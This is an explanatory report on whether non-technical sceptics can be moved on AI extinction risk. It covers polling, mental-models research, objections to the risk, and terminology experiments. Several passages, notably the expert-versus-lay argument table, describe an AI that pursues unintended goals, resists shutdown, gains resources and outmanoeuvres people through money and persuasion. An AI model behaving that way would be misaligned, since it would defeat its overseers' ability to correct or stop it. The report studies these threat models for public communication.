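# Whether non-technical sceptics can be moved to act on future AI risks, and by what means

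## The audience, its doubts and the ways of reaching it

Public communication about AI risk explains to people outside the field what could go wrong with artificial intelligence and what might prevent it. Some harms are already visible, such as lost jobs, scams and damage to children. Others are mostly still to come, and the gravest is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who wants governments to act early on that risk needs support from people who will never read a technical paper, many of whom think the subject sounds like the plot of a film.

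The listener worries about AI, has no technical training and distrusts stories about future technology. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, comes close to this description. The Los Angeles Times, in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), quoted him on his main worry, the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictures driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, said that people relate to it, and would not say how he thinks things will end. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added. Theusch is undecided about the larger danger rather than flatly disbelieving, and he sees no role for himself in addressing it.

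### Concern, salience and mobilisation

People can be concerned about something without ranking it high among the world's problems, and can rank it high without acting on it. Pollsters measure concern by raising the subject and asking people what they think. In the poll behind the Theusch interview, which the Associated Press ran with the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow".

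Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they think important. In a Marquette poll before the 2026 midterm elections, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs, but they ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

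Mobilisation means signing, writing, donating, joining, protesting or voting. In the 2026 midterms, 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on ballots in ten states. By a count cited in The Free Press Journal, voters sided against the industry on all but one, though other trackers counted differently and some results were still coming in. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, added that political committees friendly to the industry struggled to turn their spending into victories.

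AI can bring people to the polls, but it is unclear whether the risk of extinction can. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, opponents of data centers mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* judged the fear of extinction and the anger at data centers to be two distinct channels of opposition, and the reasons voters gave fit that reading.

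### Opinion in 2026

General concern about AI had risen well before the summer. Pew Research Center, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), asked 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Over the next twenty years, 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs. Fewer people worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

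Over the summer, Americans heard warnings about rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and slip out of their developers' control. Opinion barely changed on at least one measure. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported 53%. A question about daily life is perhaps a poor measure of fear of a runaway system, so this result does not prove that the warnings had no effect.

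Pollsters also asked directly about human survival, in quite different words. Besides Quinnipiac, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported the results. Ipsos ran a third poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported the figures. The wording below comes from the published reports.

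| Reported by | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze Media | Fieldwork 13–15 September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
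| The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

The table's figures of 73%, 63% and 33% are all accurate, and they differ mostly because the questions set different thresholds. Being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen is a very low one. Public First's top two answers add up to 37%, close to the 33% who chose "high risk" for Ipsos, so about a third is probably the fairest short estimate of how many Americans take the danger seriously. Firm disbelief is rarer than one might expect. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, published by the Russian site 72news.ru, reports that 15% in the Politico poll saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. Public First's numbers may reflect a peak in concern, because it was polling just as former and current employees of the AI company Anthropic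 were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone.

The Ipsos figures also give a rough size for the audience. About 65% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Even if they included everyone who rated extinction a high risk, 32% of Americans would still see a high risk to jobs but not of extinction.

Far fewer people bring up the danger themselves. In the summer of 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. A year earlier, when the pollster YouGov offered Britons a list that included AI, about 17% picked it. The researchers guessed that people may not think of AI as a cause of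 extinction but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. The 9% estimate predates the events of 2026, and the share could well be higher now. Even so, it suggests that the table above shows what people will grant when someone else raises the subject.

Americans rank AI higher as a fear than as a voting priority. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, AI "harming the political process" came third in 2026 and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The survey questioned 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April. It was the first edition with questions specifically about AI, as the Greek site Gazzetta.gr noted in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, so AI's first appearance in the top ten cannot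 show that the fear grew. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list of voters' priorities in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, published on 29 October 2026. In an NBC exit poll a few days later, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but a voter can call several issues major, so this figure doesn't show how AI ranked against other issues.

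Nearly all of this evidence is American. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in the West. Advice that suits a worried American public may not suit countries where people are more hopeful about AI.

### The inferential gap

The argument from driverless trucks to human extinction depends on several claims that Theusch may never have heard. Developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A system trained this way can end up pursuing something nobody intended. If it is capable enough, it may have reason to resist a shutdown, and people may not manage to stop it in time. The inferential gap, or inferential distance, is the number of unfamiliar steps like these between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion.

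Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known voices warning of extinction from AI, argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people systematically underestimate how many steps they need to explain an idea. He wrote that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who had found an oasis had to explain where it was, but not what an oasis was or why water is good to drink. Explanations needed at most one new concept. Yudkowsky thought that people still expect this, so explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

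Listeners make the matching mistake of taking a speaker for a liar or an idiot when they cannot see the support for a claim. In a small band that judgement was right, and people still apply it to claims that rest on a hundred steps of reasoning they have not followed. Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist has learned from the history of science why simplicity should count for so much. Other people have not, so they hear a middling argument pressed with strange confidence, and the biologist concludes that they are stupid.

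His remedy is to start from what the audience already accepts and to justify each step before relying on it. He warns that a speaker will lose the audience if he visibly gives an argument more weight than they have reason to give it, or if he inadvertently reveals how far behind they are, because they will hear condescension.

The essay contains no data, and its story about ancestral bands is conjecture. The practical advice doesn't depend on that story, since experts could underestimate the gap simply because they have forgotten what it was like not to know. The choice of example matters more for AI risk. The biologist is right about evolution, so a listener who rejects the argument must be missing something. But someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction may either be missing a step or have noticed that one is weak, and the number of steps doesn't settle which.

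### Four diagnoses

There are at least four accounts of why such a listener stays unmoved, and they call for different remedies.

The scepticism may come from the wording. "Superintelligence" and "existential risk" sound like something from a film, and listeners may dismiss the claim as fiction before considering it. If so, a terminology change that leaves the claim the same ought to be enough to overcome the scepticism, and two randomly chosen groups given the same claim under different names should differ in how much they believe it. The guess at Rethink Priorities that people fear looking silly supports this explanation, since a respectable label would make the claim less embarrassing to accept. But Theusch brought up *The Terminator* unprompted, as something that people relate to, so the association with film may make the danger easier to understand even where it makes it harder to believe.

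Another possibility is that the message ignores what the audience already believes. People have a mental model of what causes a risk and what could stop it, and most Americans see other people as the main danger with AI. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found the same order. A speaker who opens with a machine that acts on its own is therefore starting with the less common fear. If this diagnosis is right, framing (choosing which aspect of an issue to put first) should work, and the best opening will depend on the listener's own reasons for doubt. In the CBS News poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects, which hints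 that the diagnosis is right. However, this correlation does not show whether talking about jobs would make anyone more concerned about AI's other effects.

On Yudkowsky's account, sceptics are missing steps in the argument. The remedy is then mechanistic explanation, which shows how a cause leads to an effect. If he is right, slogans and new labels should fail, longer explanations should persuade more than shorter ones, and the people who knew least at the start should change their minds most. One could also test the account by asking listeners to retell the argument and seeing where they get stuck. But 63% of poll respondents grant at least a moderate risk without being given any explanation, so people evidently don't need the steps to agree that it could happen. The steps may still matter when that belief has to survive an argument or a request to act.

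The last diagnosis is that the audience understands the claim and reasonably rejects it. The loudest warnings come from people who sell the product. In the Politico poll about half of respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings, while 26% called them marketing to make the products look more powerful, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In the Quinnipiac University Poll 74% had little or no trust in those executives. Discounting an interested party is good practice, although saying that a product may kill people is an odd way to sell it. People who use AI more are not clearly more alarmed by it. In the Chapman survey 46% of weekly users feared its effect on politics, against 55% of people who never use it, though enthusiasts may simply use it more. If this diagnosis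 is right, a better explanation will make the disagreement clearer, and only new evidence, a disinterested source or a more modest claim should change minds. A communicator who moved such people by wording alone would have misled them. People who reject the claim might still back precautions. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, far more than rate extinction a high risk in any of these polls.

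Different people can be unmoved for different reasons. All four accounts are about belief, but Theusch also said that he saw nothing he could do. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI is used appropriately. They lacked efficacy, the belief that a proposed action or policy would work. Someone who lacks it can accept every step of the argument and still not act.

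## Finding out what the audience already believes

The obvious way to learn which diagnosis fits an audience is to ask its members, but people who write about risk often don't. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, complained that communicators typically ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around staff or a committee who may know very little about its readers. If those readers are confused or annoyed, the communicators may conclude that the public is stupid or hysterical.

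Asking people what they believe is more reliable than guessing. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and that the error grows the more their backgrounds differ. An AI researcher's guess about what a Minnesota truck driver believes is therefore unreliable.

### The mental models method

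In the 1990s, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a procedure for asking people what they already believe about a risk, which they describe in their book *Risk Communication*. One of the early subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer.

The researchers begin by turning the experts' knowledge into an influence diagram, a chart of everything that raises or lowers the risk, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For radon, it would include the soil under the house, cracks in the foundation, ventilation, the time people spend indoors and the damage to their lungs.

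Next they interview members of the audience, using questions that are as open as possible. The interviewer asks what the person knows about radon and follows up on the answer. Offering a list of answers would suggest ideas the person didn't already have, as YouGov's list of extinction risks may have done.

The researchers use the interviews to draw a second diagram, showing how lay people picture the risk, and compare it with the experts' diagram. Some of the experts' links will be missing from the lay diagram, and some lay links will be wrong. The message can leave out anything on which the diagrams agree. Long interviews reach few people, so the researchers then give a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each gap or mistake is. The writers draft the message only after these steps, and it covers what Morgan and colleagues call "the things that people need to know but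 do not already". They test it on people like the intended readers and revise it.

Studying an audience's beliefs can lead to a very narrow message. Read and Morgan studied beliefs about the fields around electrical equipment and identified one misunderstanding, about how a field's strength changes with distance from its source. Their message addressed only that misunderstanding.

The evidence on this method is favourable but thin. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, based on a literature search in February 2014, found more than 100 papers that applied the approach, but only 12 in which researchers also wrote a message and tested it. All 12 reported some benefit. Two were about radon. Atman and colleagues judged a brochure written by this method better organised than every existing brochure they compared it with. Bostrom and colleagues (1994) randomly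 assigned people to brochures and had them rate statements about radon on a scale from true to false. They also listened to people thinking aloud as they read. Readers of the new brochure did at least as well as the others on each measure.

The method's inventors took part in every American study among the 12, including both radon studies. Only five of the 12 teams reported assigning people at random, and only four tested the message on the people it was meant for. Researchers often wrote both the message and the quiz, which gave readers of their message an advantage. Downs and colleagues avoided that problem by putting the same content about sexually transmitted disease into a video and a book, and young women learned about as much from either. After six months, however, clinical tests found disease twice as often among women who had seen the comparison materials as among those who had seen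 the video.

So a message can change what people do without teaching them more than other messages do. People can also know more about a risk without being much more inclined to act on it. In a recent survey in Slovenia, knowledge of radon was only weakly associated with the intention to test for it or reduce it, according to *Contributions of the radonorm project to European and international radiation protection research*. That intention was much more strongly associated with how severe people thought the consequences were and whether they thought they were at risk themselves.

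Of the 12 studies, Maharik and Fischhoff's on nuclear power in spacecraft is probably the most similar to the AI case, because readers can do nothing about that risk in their own homes. Their brochure changed attitudes about as much as the alternatives did. A communicator who follows the method can therefore expect a better-informed audience, but not necessarily a more worried one. This is consistent with the method's aim of helping people decide for themselves, though it may disappoint a campaigner.

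### How Americans picture AI

Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for AI at the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to talk about social issues. For *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, they interviewed 11 researchers and advocates about what the public ought to understand, and then 25 members of the public for two hours each. The members of the public thought of Alexa and Fitbit before robots taking over, but they also assumed that AI inevitably improves and reasoned that it would eventually surpass humans.

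FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes four "cultural mindsets", habits of thought so familiar that people don't notice them. One person can hold several, even when they conflict.

- **AI as innovation.** People think of technology as a tool for making life easier, and so as basically good. They find it hard to think critically about its harms, or to notice AI outside apps and devices, such as the scoring systems that public agencies use to make decisions.
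- **AI versus humans.** People picture AI as an opponent that will take their jobs and make them lazier or dumber. They lose sight of the humans who design it, choose its data and decide how to use it, and AI seems more independent than it is.
- **AI as a consumer product.** AI looks like a luxury that some can afford and others can't. It is then hard to see how a system could harm someone who never bought it.
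- **Bad actors.** People believe that the technology itself is objective, so when something goes wrong they blame whoever misused it. They overlook the companies and the market that produced the system, and underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

Which beliefs count as obstacles depends on what the speaker wants to convey. The FrameWorks Institute wants people to understand how AI repeats and amplifies social bias. It treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception and recommends definitions of AI partly because they calm that fear. Someone who warns of extinction would judge the same beliefs differently. A person who sees AI as humanity's opponent already accepts part of that warning, though perhaps for the wrong reason, since they may imagine a machine that hates people, and the expert argument needs only one that is indifferent to them. The bad-actors mindset is an obstacle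 for both kinds of communicator because it excludes disasters that nobody intended.

The 2021 interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and 25 people can reveal a way of thinking without showing how common it is.

### Reasons for rejecting the extinction warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that many scientists and technology executives signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, which asked 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could count under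 several themes.

| Reason given | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

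These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, not of the public. David Moss, who wrote the study, corrected a reader who took 23.4% to be the share of Americans who don't believe in the risk. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, and the median answer was 15%.

Many in the largest group objected to the statement's ranking of AI alongside other dangers. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." People who reject that ranking may still support precautions. Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger respondents cited other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), but the researchers had not set out to test for an age difference and want a larger study to confirm it.

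Those who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of present systems as reason enough to ignore the risk. One of them couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Such weakness justifies ignoring the risk only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if there will be time to respond once it does. The respondents may have believed one of these things without writing it down. They were judging the AI of 2023, so a repeat of the survey might find fewer such answers.

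Hardly any respondents complained that the statement sounded like science fiction. This is evidence that wording is not the main problem, but only if people report their reasons accurately, and they may not. Someone who finds extinction by computer absurd may give a more respectable reason in a survey. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, so some respondents may have given the objection it most readily suggested. Others may have had several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so answering the one they wrote down would not change their minds.

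Group loyalty is another possible hidden cause. One reader of the study suspected that people really ask whether anyone like them worries about AI, and that the "nerdy white men" who issue most of the warnings put others off. Moss replied that women were more supportive than men of regulation and of a pause in AI research in Rethink Priorities' surveys, which is some evidence against this version of the theory.

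Researchers can test whether an objection is a real reason for someone's scepticism or a rationalisation by answering it. They could take people who say that AI can always be switched off, and randomly give them either a reply about shutdown or an equally good reply to an objection they never raised. If the reply about shutdown moves them more, their scepticism rested at least partly on that objection.

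### Objections that survive an explanation

The mental models method assumes that the experts' diagram is more accurate than the public's. This is a fair assumption for radon, though even there the method's inventors had doubts about relying on it too heavily. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom questioned the habit of calling expert estimates the "real" risk and lay views a flawed version of it. Experts disagree about how to combine the probability of a harm with its size, and deciding what counts as a harm requires a value judgement.

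No agreed expert diagram exists for extinction from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technologists. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, so the counts are weak evidence of how expert opinion divides. But they show that people can know the subject well and still reject the warning.

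Koçak and colleagues compare two of these guests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI runs, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He argues that AI develops gradually, that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also thinks a personal AI assistant could block another system's manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers permanent control of AI impossible. He argues that enormously complex software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while the system rewrites itself, and that there would be no second attempt after a failure that killed everyone.

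Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. People live with many technologies that carry no guarantee, and lacking one doesn't make a technology likely to fail. LeCun draws on a history of attacks from which people recovered, but that history cannot show that defences would hold against an attack that left no chance to recover. Someone who sides with LeCun is making a different forecast, not failing to follow the argument.

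In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate three other objections as premises and conclusions, and find all three inadequate. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. The group is therefore not neutral, but it reconstructs the objections fairly.

In the objection from checkpoints, disaster would require people to make a series of mistakes. They would have to build a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. They would then have to give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let the system near dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. People would have a chance to stop at each step. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build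 one". Blake Richards and co-authors added that such a system would depend on people for energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are worth little. By definition it would plan and persuade better than people, so it could make money on financial markets and talk people into helping it. They accept that the earlier checkpoints are real, as do those who warn of extinction, and they describe the proposed pause as an attempt to use one. When they discount the later checkpoints, they assume that such a system could arrive before people had practised controlling weaker ones, which many sceptics doubt. The objection they are answering also has a gap, because a chance to stop is useful only if somebody takes it, and companies or countries in a race may recognise the chance and carry on anyway.

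Others object that AI endangers people only through human failings such as carelessness, malice and weak regulation. They conclude that scenarios of machine takeover need few resources of their own, since there are good reasons to correct these failings anyway. Swoboda and colleagues answer that one may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that the objection becomes trivially true if every possible disaster counts as human failure, and that people may be unable to correct their failings well enough with only one chance. A communicator can concede much of the objection, because it supports better regulation and more careful developers, which many who warn of extinction also want.

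The best-known complaint is probably that talk of extinction is a distraction. Critics say it feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives a leading role in policy and draws lawmakers towards future systems, so harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy get less attention. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. A few decisions in one state can't show how attention or money moved overall, and they accept that some trade-offs may exist. The complaint is also separate from the question of whether the danger is real, so someone can believe in the risk and still think that people talk about it too much.

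Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts instead that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people value without wanting it. That is certainly possible, but the reply doesn't show how often it would happen.

Sceptics can also object on arithmetic grounds. Suppose the argument has six steps, and a listener gives each an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% a step, it is below 2%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. A defender of the argument can answer that disaster could come about in other ways, so the total risk is higher than the figure for any one argument, and that a 2% chance of extinction would justify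 a lot of caution. Both answers are sound, but the listener's doubt about this argument is still reasonable.

### An expert chain beside a lay chain

The left-hand column below follows Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument about AI with the wrong goals. The lay column combines comments from several Rethink Priorities respondents, so it doesn't describe any one person.

| Expert link | Lay counterpart | Difference | Message it calls for |
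|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can't specify exactly what they want, so an AI ends up with a goal they did not intend | AI does only what people program it to do | Mistake | Developers train AI and don't write out its behaviour. Show a system that did what people asked but not what they wanted |
| 2. Whatever the goal, staying switched on and gaining resources help to achieve it | AI has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over | Missing link | A system needs no feelings to protect itself, only a task that it can't finish once it is off |
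| 3. AI improves quickly until it far exceeds human abilities | AI is nowhere near that level | Disputed forecast | Give the evidence on the pace of progress, say that experts disagree, and explain why safeguards take time to build |
| 4. People see that something is wrong and try to correct the AI, and it resists | Someone can just turn it off | Missing link | Explain link 2 first, then how a system might avoid a shutdown |
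| 5. It outmanoeuvres them | It has no physical body, so it can't do much | Part mistake, part dispute | Show how software can act through money, networks and people, and admit that experts disagree about whether it would win |
| 6. People lose control for good and may die out | War, pandemics and climate change matter more | Different priority | Drop the comparison and propose a particular precaution |

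Only the first row describes a plain mistake. A communicator who treated all six as gaps in knowledge would lecture people about their priorities and present a disputed forecast as fact. A short answer to "just turn it off" tends to fail because it depends on a step the listener has never heard. Explaining all six links to everyone would be wasteful. A person who already expects AI to surpass humans, as FrameWorks' interviewees did, may need no argument for the third link except about timing. The largest group of objectors is in the last row, where explanation is likely to help least.

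Much of the table is guesswork because the survey comments were short and nobody could ask follow-up questions. If someone trusts the off switch, an interviewer would ask who would press it and when. That person may simply be picturing a plug in a wall, or may be raising a version of the checkpoints objection, and the two need different replies.

Lay people often picture a human villain, whom the expert chain leaves out. Experts also describe a second chain, in which someone uses AI to make a weapon they could not have made alone. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which Urbina and co-authors (2022) repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A listener who blames bad actors already accepts most of this second chain and needs only to hear how AI would help such people. However, that listener may support limits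 on who can use powerful systems and still see no need for limits on what the systems do by themselves. A communicator who wants support for both kinds of limit will have to explain both chains.

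## Changing the words

The easiest remedy a communicator can try is a new label. If a listener hears "superintelligence" and thinks of a film, the communicator can use another term. But new terms can serve quite different purposes, and only some of them help show whether the old term was the problem.

Changing the words can remove an unwanted association. A campaigner might say "AI that people can't switch off" instead of "rogue AI", hoping that listeners won't think of *The Terminator*. It can also make a claim easier to understand. "Misalignment" is the field's term for an AI pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, and the longer phrase will be clearer to almost everybody. Both count as terminology change because the claim stays the same.

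A new word can also change the claim. Someone who switches from warning of "extinction" to warning of "serious harm" will probably get more people to agree, but to a weaker claim. The switch may be sensible, but the extra agreement isn't evidence that the audience objected to the word.

### Renaming climate change

Most of the good experiments on renaming a danger are about the climate. In 2019 the Guardian announced that it would use "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" because its editor thought "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle". In *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) tested whether such terms have more effect by randomly assigning 5,137 US residents to one of five terms. They asked participants how familiar the term was, how concerned they were, how urgent the problem seemed, and whether they would support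 climate-friendly policies or eat less red meat. The percentages for familiarity below come from USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”* and those for concern from National Observer (2024).

| Outcome | "Climate change" and "global warming" | "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" | "Climate justice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the term | Close to 90% | In between | 33% |
| Concerned | About 70% | 65% | 48% |
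| Perceived urgency | Highest | No higher than for the familiar terms | Lowest |
| Support for climate policy | Little difference | Little difference | Lowest |
| Willing to eat less red meat | Little difference | Little difference | Lowest |

"Crisis" and "emergency" did no better, even though they are stronger words. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who led the study, attributes this to their unfamiliarity. "You can't be concerned about something that you're not familiar with," she told National Observer. The terms that more people knew also produced more concern, and people who didn't know the term they were given were generally less concerned and less willing to act. That last comparison is weaker evidence, because people weren't randomly assigned to know a term. Those who had never heard of a "climate emergency" may simply pay less attention to the climate.

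Settled opinions may be another reason. USC Price School reports that 91% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "climate change". That 54-point gap is much larger than the gap of about five points between the familiar terms and the urgent ones. Most people had formed an opinion on the subject long before a researcher showed them a new name for it. Bruine de Bruin, in *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change*, also mentions studies suggesting that strong phrases like "climate crisis" could backfire if they don't resonate.

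"Climate justice" is different because it changes the claim. Activists use it to present climate change as a human rights issue, in which poor people suffer most from a problem they did least to cause. The term could have scored low because people did not know the phrase or because they disputed the idea, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Other researchers got much the same result. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 6,132 people in total, the first across 63 countries and the second in the United States. Participants read a definition of climate change in which only the term varied, from "greenhouse gases" to "global heating" and, in the American experiment, "global boiling" (Young, 2025, *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*). In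 the first experiment, about three-quarters said they were willing to act, whichever term they saw. Among the 1,601 Americans in the second, the term also made no difference to concern or to support for policies such as carbon taxes. An earlier experiment, which the magazine Grist reported, found that "crisis" and "emergency" did not change people's emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help (efficacy).

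Climate labels may have mattered more in the past. Bruine de Bruin cites older surveys in which Democrats took "global warming" more seriously than "climate change", while Republicans did the reverse. Frank Luntz, an adviser to the George W. Bush administration, was credited with popularising "climate change". The partisan difference has since faded, and The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in “climate change”* (2020) reported that the choice of term no longer seemed to matter.

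Americans have heard about global warming for decades, which limits how far the climate results apply to AI. Many are still forming a view of AI, so the choice of label might influence them more. The finding that unfamiliar words work less well seems more likely to apply. A communicator who replaces "extinction" with a new phrase gives up a word that everyone knows.

Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) argues that the choice of terms still matters, even if it doesn't inspire anyone to act. A writer can choose "emergency" because it is accurate, while accepting that it won't persuade anyone to act.

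### Words that people think they understand

The case for plain language is stronger than the case for alarming language. Ignon reports in *Climate change challenge* that Americans interviewed for a study published in 2021 felt climate experts were talking over their heads with terms such as "mitigation" and "carbon-dioxide removal". The interviewees also suggested simpler wording.

Asking people whether a word is clear may not show whether they understand it. Wege, Kause and Bruine de Bruin interviewed Germans about terms from the reports of the UN's climate panel. The interviewees first rated most of the terms as easy, but when they discussed them, they didn't know some, were confused about the details of others, and were unsure how the terms related to the climate. Some interviewees voiced mistrust. They also found every sentence they were shown too long and complicated, so replacing single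 words would not have solved the problem.

The vocabulary of AI risk may be worse in this respect, since many of its terms are everyday words with special meanings. Theusch, the truck driver, could call "AI safety" perfectly clear while thinking it means driverless trucks that don't crash. "Agent" may suggest an estate agent or a spy. A speaker can discover such misunderstandings by asking listeners to explain the term in their own words.

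### The dispute over "longtermism"

The people who worry most about existential risk have argued about labels too. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Some also believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, is a key moral priority of our time.

In *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (2022), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander observed that "long-termism" was taking up a growing share of the movement's branding, including the names or slogans of its funds and the publicity for the philosopher William MacAskill's forthcoming book, *What We Owe The Future*. Alexander preferred "existential risk" for outsiders. He thought it would lead them to question what matters, whether there is really a high chance that everyone will die soon, rather than whether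 anyone can predict how their actions will affect the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed that the name "long-termism" causes confusion, and argued in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?* that reducing existential risk seems important even without big philosophical ideas.

MacAskill replied in the comments on *Long-termism vs. existential risk* that the best wording depends on the listener and the setting, so the movement should try several labels and see which catch on. He said that in earlier tests by Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public had responded similarly well to both ideas. As names for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done better than "existential risk". Another commenter replied that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about risk, which if anything supported Alexander.

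MacAskill also worried that a campaign about existential risk would in practice be a campaign about AI, because most people who work on existential risk think that most of it comes from AI. Many people hated that idea, he wrote, and saw it as "a tech bro issue, or doomsday cultism". A broader label would presumably only delay this reaction until the audience learned what the campaign was about.

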